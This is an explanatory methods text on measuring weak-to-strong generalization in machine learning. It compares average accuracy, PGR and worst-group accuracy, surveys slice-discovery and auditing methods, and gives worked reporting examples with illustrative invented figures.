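| Method | Model under test | Precision at ten | Share of the whole found group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Ordinary network | 53% | 5% |
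| GEORGE | Ordinary network | 34% | 15% |
| HiBug2 | Ordinary network | 25% | 25% |
| Spotlight | Ordinary network | 5% | 5% |
| CB-SLICE | Concept model | 83% | 76% |

The last column matters more for scoring a student. If 5% of a found group's examples came from the minority and the rest from the majority, the student in Example A would score 94.6% on it, the same as its overall average, although its minority accuracy is 30%. If 76% came from the minority, it would score about 46%. Domino's best ten images might help someone guess the cue, but its groups are too mixed for measuring minority accuracy.

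CB-SLICE has a large advantage in this comparison. It works only on models that first predict human-readable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use them to choose a label. Training such a model requires concept labels, and on Waterbirds these include the background, so the cue was already labelled. Domino reached 62% and 24% on the same concept model. CB-SLICE also groups only misclassified images, so its groups always have 0% accuracy, and a researcher would have to use the concepts it identifies to define groups that also contain correctly classified images.

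A much simpler method is to group examples by true label and predicted label. *Domino* (2022) reports that this did well on spurious correlations in all three datasets tested, and sometimes better than Domino itself. This makes sense because, when a model relies heavily on the background, most of the waterbirds it misclassifies as landbirds will be on land.

Precision at ten also doesn't show how much of a known group a method has missed. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that a method may split a known group or merge several, so the share it recovers depends on how researchers match the groups it finds to the known ones.

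#### Groups found in real data

Bissoto and colleagues applied a simplified version of Domino to X-rays, using the classifier's predictions and image features from a separate pretrained model. It found 15 groups, with accuracies from 61% to 92%. Accuracy ranged only from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded information such as age, sex and type of scan.

In the group with 61% accuracy, the classifier detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the other patients, so it labelled nearly every image positive. The algorithm had used the classifier's predictions to form the groups, and this group collected images that were predicted to be positive. The low accuracy is real, but the group doesn't show which feature of the images caused the errors.

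A low-scoring group may also be hard for any model. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of patient subgroups, notes that the best achievable score can differ between groups. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the ceiling's accuracy on the same group gives some idea of what is achievable.

As when picking the worst group, the researcher should find the groups on one set of images and score the models on another. Otherwise, if a group is chosen because the supervisor made many mistakes on it, some of those mistakes will have been bad luck, and the student will appear to improve more than it did. Choosing groups by the student's mistakes would make the student appear to improve less than it did. Bissoto and colleagues formed groups on validation images and scored them on test images.

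#### Auditing and predicted group labels

Auditing means training a second model, the auditor, to predict from the input when the first model is wrong. If the auditor can do this on new examples, the mistakes have something in common. In Example A, the student makes 108 mistakes, 70 of them on the minority. An auditor that learned to recognize the minority would flag its 100 examples, on which the student's error rate is 70%. If the mistakes were scattered at random, the student's error rate on any 100 flagged examples would be about 5.4%.

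Auditing needs true labels but no list of suspected cues. A negative result could just mean that the auditor was too weak or had too few mistakes to learn from.

Sometimes the training data have group labels but the test data do not. Maxson and colleagues train a model to predict the group of each test example, then weight the example by its group probabilities so that rare groups count for more. On one collection of datasets, ordinary balanced accuracy correlated at 0.95 with performance on the largest subtype of the rare class, but only at 0.19 with performance on the smallest. With predicted weights, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.44, and with true group labels they were 0.71 and 0.59. Judging from the reported p-values, there were only about eight datasets, so these correlations are rough.

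### Reversing the suspected cue

A researcher who already suspects that the student relies on a particular cue can build test examples in which that cue points to the wrong answer. These examples need no separate group labelling, because the researcher decides which cue each one gets.

ImageNet-9 comes close to this, although about one in nine of its random test backgrounds still matches the object. If a model scores 90% on matching backgrounds and 70% on random ones, its accuracy on mismatched backgrounds is $(9 \times 70 - 90)/8$, or 67.5%. With only two classes, half of the random backgrounds would match, so the same scores would imply 50% on mismatched backgrounds. Giving every object a background from the wrong class would measure that accuracy directly.

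Cutting out an object and pasting it onto another image can cause a model to make mistakes even if the background has no effect on its answer. In a fair comparison, every object is therefore pasted, some onto a new background of the same class and others onto one from a different class. Any difference in accuracy between the two sets is then more likely to come from the background.

Without any true labels, a researcher can also show a model the same bird on water and on land and count how often its answer changes. If the supervisor changes its answer on 40% of birds and the student on 25%, the student relies less on the background. The researcher must still measure accuracy, because a classifier that always answers "landbird" never changes its answer.

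Researchers can also plant a cue in the training data. Bissoto and colleagues added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to X-rays, so that each mark correlated with disease in training but was equally common in sick and healthy patients in the test set. Their algorithm found groups for all four combinations of the two marks. When they split the test images by only one mark, as someone who knew of only that cue would do, they missed much larger differences in accuracy. A reversed-cue test has the same limitation, since it covers only the cues that someone thought to reverse. The two marks were designed to have a strong effect, so the algorithm's success doesn't show that it would find a subtle cue.

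Burns and colleagues ran initial experiments with artificial errors in the weak labels. Students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate, and the confidence loss could help even when the errors were easy to imitate. Planting a cue in the supervisor's training data would extend this approach to groups, because the researcher would know in advance which examples the supervisor was likely to mislabel.

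### Smaller groups inside the groups

Whichever method a researcher uses, each group may contain a smaller one on which the student does worse. Konforti and colleagues found an example on Waterbirds. Their model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its mistakes. In one group of landbirds that it misclassified as waterbirds, the model had wrongly identified the birds as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. A test that varied only the background would miss this error.

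Adding more attributes soon leaves too few examples in each group. Ten yes-or-no attributes and two classes make 2,048 groups, so a test set of 10,000 would average about five examples per group. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* acknowledges this problem and reports imprecise estimates even for the groups it uses. In the extreme case, every example is its own group, and any model that makes a mistake has a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

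A model with a 5.4% error rate is wrong every time on the subset made up of its mistakes. The best reply to this objection is that those mistakes matter as a group only if something other than the mistakes themselves identifies them. For example, waterbirds on land could become common after deployment, and a student could learn the rule that misclassifies them. Unrelated mistakes are unlikely to become more frequent together unless an attacker searches for them one by one.

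A researcher can limit a claim about worst-group accuracy to groups above a stated size that are defined by a given set of attributes or that a particular auditor can find. A better auditor might find a group that the first one missed. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the auditor should probably be at least as capable as the student, because a small model may be unable to detect the cue that misleads a larger one.

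## Which numbers to report and how to read them

Testing three models on several groups produces a dozen or more numbers, but a paper's abstract usually includes only one or two. In weak-to-strong research, these are mostly PGR and plain accuracy.

### What recent papers report

Nine weak-to-strong papers from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of current practice. The sample is small and not systematic. It leans towards work on biased or shifted data, so it probably overstates how common group scores are. The table covers six of the nine:

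| Paper | Main scores | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | Accuracy and PGR | PGR measures the fraction of the gap that weak supervision recovers |
| Shi and colleagues | Accuracy and PGR | PGR reflects how fully training has brought out the large model's abilities |
| Jeon and colleagues | Accuracy and PGR, or win rate for chat models | PGR on the new data shows how well weak labels improve the student despite the shift |
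| Xue and colleagues | Student's error and PredGap | PredGap captures what the student loses through weak supervision |
| Somerstep and colleagues | Whether the student would approach the true answers as data grow | A successful method should give a consistent estimate of the target function |
| Liu and colleagues | Gain in average and in worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy can serve as a measure of fairness |

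In one of the other three papers, Dong and colleagues compare the student with a strong baseline. Goel and colleagues split the examples by which models got them right, and Pawelczyk and colleagues measure fairness and robustness. Of the nine papers, only the one by Liu and colleagues reports worst-group accuracy.

The reasons given for PGR support dividing the gain by the gap, but they don't bear on whether to average over all examples first. The practice of averaging seems to come from the benchmarks. Lang and colleagues, for instance, used three datasets from OpenAI's collection, which has balanced classes but no group labels.

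### The case for the average

If people will use a model on the same mix of cases as the test set, they need to know its average accuracy. An average of 94% means about six mistakes per hundred cases, and worst-group accuracy can't provide that estimate.

The test set may not match the data the model will be used on. Liu and colleagues note that medical labels may favour certain patient groups, legal datasets may overrepresent some jurisdictions, and driving data may come mostly from certain kinds of weather. A test set from the same source would have the same skew. Weak-to-strong experiments are an analogy for people supervising models on tasks that people can't grade. A match is even less likely in that situation, because people can only build a test set from tasks they can grade.

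One good defense of average accuracy is that the test mix is at least a real one, and that anyone who expects a different mix can reweight the results. Reweighting requires the accuracy for each group, so this defense is also a reason to publish those accuracies.

The average also needs no group labels, which most datasets lack. Some datasets do have usable labels. When Shi and colleagues filtered out the weak model's inconsistent answers, stricter filtering lowered the average difficulty of the training data from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of questions on counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%. The same topic and difficulty labels could show whether the student does worse on the topics that filtering made rarer. But the student could score well on every topic and still rely on a shortcut that cuts across topics, so a reader might find good scores more reassuring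 than they should be.

The average's other advantage is that it is steadier. On 2,000 examples, the average accuracy of the student in Example A, 94.6%, has a margin of error of about 1 point, while its accuracy on the 100 minority examples, 30%, has a margin of about 9. But the average is steadier partly because the minority barely affects it. The student's 10-point loss on the minority moves the average by only half a point, which is well inside the average's margin.

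### The case for the worst group

Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy for every mix of the tested groups, which is useful because nobody knows exactly what cases people will bring to a model after its release. One objection is that it guards against a mix made up only of the worst group, which will almost never occur, and that this protection involves a tradeoff.

In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% but lowered the natural-mix average from 97.0% to 93.5%. On 1,000 images with the training mix, it would make 35 more mistakes. About 12 of the images would show waterbirds on land. If these are the worst group for both models, group DRO would make about three fewer mistakes on them and 38 more on everything else. That trade is worthwhile only if a mistake on a waterbird on land is at least about twelve times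 as bad as any other mistake.

If the other groups keep their relative proportions, group DRO has higher average accuracy than ordinary training once waterbirds on land make up more than about 12% of the images. Someone who thinks their share could rise that high should choose group DRO, but ordinary training is the better choice for anyone confident that it will stay near 1%.

Papers on worst-group methods can understate the loss in average accuracy by reporting a group-balanced average. Kim and colleagues adapted a model for tabular data so that it did much better on the worst group while keeping "competitive mean group accuracy". In their simulation, the model's weight on labelled rows from an example's own group rose from 23% to 56% for a typical minority example and fell from 97% to 64% for a typical majority example. That fall could plausibly make the model less accurate on majority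 examples. If each of the two majority groups lost 10 points and each of the two minority groups gained 20, mean group accuracy would rise by 5 points, but average accuracy on the simulation's training mix, which is 90% majority, would fall by 7.

Another argument for reporting worst-group accuracy is that mistakes concentrated in one group do more harm than scattered ones. A person whose cases all belong to the minority in Example A would get a wrong answer seven times out of ten. In a related point about supervision, *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a few annotators may not represent the range of human opinion, and that biased preferences are particularly unacceptable where safety is concerned.

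Concentration is not the same as cost, however. A rare group may involve trivial mistakes and a common group serious ones. Someone who can estimate the costs should calculate the expected cost per case,

$$\sum_g p_g\, c_g\,(1-a_g),$$

where $p_g$ is the group's share of cases, $c_g$ the cost of a mistake in it and $a_g$ the model's accuracy on it. In Example A, the student has a lower expected cost than its supervisor unless a minority mistake costs more than 5.7 times as much as a majority one. This is an average again, with different weights. Worst-group accuracy is more useful when both the shares and the costs are unknown, though it still treats a mistake in one group as equal to a mistake in any other.

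#### Copied mistakes

A student can beat its supervisor by averaging out random errors in the weak labels. That is useful, but if human supervisors have systematic blind spots, the important test is whether the student gets those cases right. A student that copies the blind spots has failed on the cases that matter most, even if its average accuracy is high.

Somerstep and colleagues use an even stricter standard, which is whether the student's predictions would approach the true function as the data grow. A student with a PGR of 80% could still fail this test. In their framework, plain training on weak labels fails it because the weak labels and the strong model's earlier training data are both biased, and mixing two biased sources generally does not remove the bias.

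Worst-group accuracy, like average accuracy, doesn't measure how much a student copies its supervisor's mistakes. A student may do badly on a group because it would have learned the same shortcut from true labels, which is why the choice of ceiling matters. A student can also have a higher worst-group accuracy than its supervisor while copying the supervisor's mistakes, or making new ones, in another group.

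For judging whether the student improved on its supervisor, the lowest gain of any group is probably a better measure. The student's gain on any mix is a weighted mean of its group gains. With $q_g$ for the weight of group $g$, $S_g$ for the student's accuracy and $W_g$ for the supervisor's,

$$\sum_g q_g\,(S_g - W_g)\ \ge\ \min_g\,(S_g - W_g).$$

If the lowest group gain is positive, the student beats its supervisor on every mix of the groups. If it is −15 points, the student is 15 points worse than its supervisor on some mix. A rise in worst-group accuracy doesn't guarantee that the student beats its supervisor on every mix. But the lowest measured gain, like any minimum, tends to be too low when there are many small groups.

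### A minimum report

Since each measure is suited to a different question, a paper with group labels should publish enough for readers to calculate all of them. Example B, in which the student improves on two groups and gets worse on a third, illustrates what to report. Suppose its test set has 2,000 examples, with 10% in group 1, 10% in group 2 and 80% in group 3. Accuracies are in percent and gains are in percentage points.

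| | Examples | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gain | PGR and the gap behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 200 | 40 | 65 | 80 | +25 | 62.5% of 40 points |
| Group 2 | 200 | 70 | 55 | 85 | −15 | −100% of 15 points |
| Group 3 | 1,600 | 95 | 97 | 98 | +2 | 67% of 3 points |
| Average on this mix | 2,000 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 94.9 | +2.6 | 33% of 7.9 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | 200 | 40 (group 1) | 55 (group 2) | 80 (group 1) | +15 | 37.5% of 40 points |
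| Lowest group gain | 200 | – | – | – | −15 (group 2) | – |

Some facts about training belong beside the scores. These entries are invented, like the accuracies:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | Small model, fine-tuned on 5,000 true labels |
| Ceiling | Large model, ordinary training on the student's 5,000 examples with true labels, no group labels |
| Settings | Learning rate and stopping point chosen by agreement with held-out weak labels; test set used once |

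Printing the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling beside PGR makes the ratio much harder to misread. On the science questions in SciQ, the best student model in Lang and colleagues' experiments gained 18.6 points over a GPT-2 supervisor, for a PGR of 65% on a gap of 28.7 points. With the stronger Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, the same method gained only 6.8 points, but its PGR was 71% because the gap was 9.6 points.

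In a more extreme case, Shi and colleagues' method raised a Llama 3 student's GSM8K accuracy from 75.2% to 81.5% and its PGR from 7% to 120%. Those figures imply a gap of only about 5.6 points, or 73 of the 1,319 test problems. Their DeepSeek student gained more accuracy, from 62.4% to 72.9%, but its PGR rose only from 51% to 90%, because its gap was about 27 points.

The entry for the supervisor matters because papers create supervisors in different ways. Shi and colleagues used chat models as released, without fine-tuning them on true labels for the task. That fine-tuning would probably have made the supervisors more accurate and the gaps smaller.

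Jeon and colleagues give a useful model for reporting settings. In their image experiments with shifted data, they used 70% of the new data to train the student, 10% to choose settings and 20% to test. They chose the learning rate and the number of training steps by validation loss. A complete entry would also specify whether the validation labels were true or weak.

#### The verdict on Example B

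Each headline number gives a different impression of the same student:

| Number on its own | Value | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in average accuracy | +2.6 points | A modest success |
| Overall PGR | 33% | A third of the possible improvement |
| Gain in worst-group accuracy | +15 points | A large success, especially for the weakest group |
| Lowest group gain | −15 points | A failure |

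The full table shows that the student makes 50 fewer mistakes than its supervisor on group 1 and 32 fewer on group 3, but 30 more on group 2. That 15-point loss is too large to be sampling error, because the margin of error with 200 examples is at most about 12 points. The ceiling, which is the large model trained on the same examples with correct labels, reached 85% on group 2, so the weak labels are the likely cause of the loss.

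The student is the better choice for someone whose cases match the test mix. If group 2 becomes more common and the other two groups keep their relative proportions, the supervisor becomes the better choice once group 2 exceeds about 23% of cases, a threshold that readers can't calculate from the four headline numbers.

A researcher without group labels can't fill in most of the first table. The best substitute is probably to report the average with its PGR and gap, the share of the supervisor's right answers that the student kept, and the share of the supervisor's wrong answers that the student corrected.

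### Average and worst group, up or down

Many papers will still report only two comparisons between student and supervisor, the change in average accuracy and the change in worst-group accuracy. Readers can draw some firm conclusions from the two together.

If worst-group accuracy rises by some number of points from supervisor to student, the supervisor's worst group gained at least that many, because the student scores at or above its own minimum on every group. Other groups may still have gotten worse. If worst-group accuracy falls, the student's worst group lost at least as many points as the fall, because the supervisor scored at or above its own minimum on that group.

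| Average | Worst group | What the student's authors can claim | What they can't claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | It is more accurate on this mix, and its lowest group accuracy is higher | Every group improved |
| Up | Down | It is more accurate on this mix | It is a safe replacement for the supervisor on other mixes |
| Down | Up | Its lowest group accuracy is higher, at a stated cost on this mix | It is more accurate in general |
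| Down | Down | It is less accurate on this mix, and at least one group got worse | It learned nothing beyond its supervisor |

**When worst-group and average accuracy both rise**, the result is the most encouraging but also the easiest to overstate. Both rise in Example B, despite the 15-point loss on group 2. A paper would have to show that the lowest group gain is not negative before claiming that the student improved on every group.

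Example A on its natural mix is the standard case in which **average accuracy rises and worst-group accuracy falls**. The claim of weak-to-strong generalization holds for that mix, and the paper should name the mix when it makes the claim. The paper should also give the minority share at which the advantage disappears, which is about 23% in Example A. If the worst group is the one where the supervisor follows a misleading cue, the result is evidence that the student has not learned to ignore the cue.

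If a student's average accuracy falls but its worst-group accuracy rises, someone who looks only at the average would reject it, perhaps wrongly. The theory of Liu and colleagues predicts this result when the supervisor's data are skewed and the student's are balanced. Whether to accept the trade depends on the future mix of groups and how harmful mistakes would be, so researchers should report both changes in percentage points. They should also check which groups lost accuracy, since worst-group accuracy can rise while groups that started well above it lose a lot.

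**If both measures fall**, the student is a poor replacement for its supervisor on this mix, but it may still be better on one of the groups. When the test set gives the two groups in Example A equal weight, the student's average accuracy is 3.5 points lower than the supervisor's and its worst-group accuracy is 10 points lower. It is still 3 points better on the majority. Anyone who can recognize the groups during use could take the student's answers on the majority and the supervisor's on the minority.

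Example A moves from the second row of the table to the fourth when only the test mix changes. The mix affects whether average accuracy rises or falls, but it doesn't affect the direction of worst-group accuracy as long as the test set includes every group. A change smaller than its margin of error should be reported as no clear change rather than as a rise or fall.
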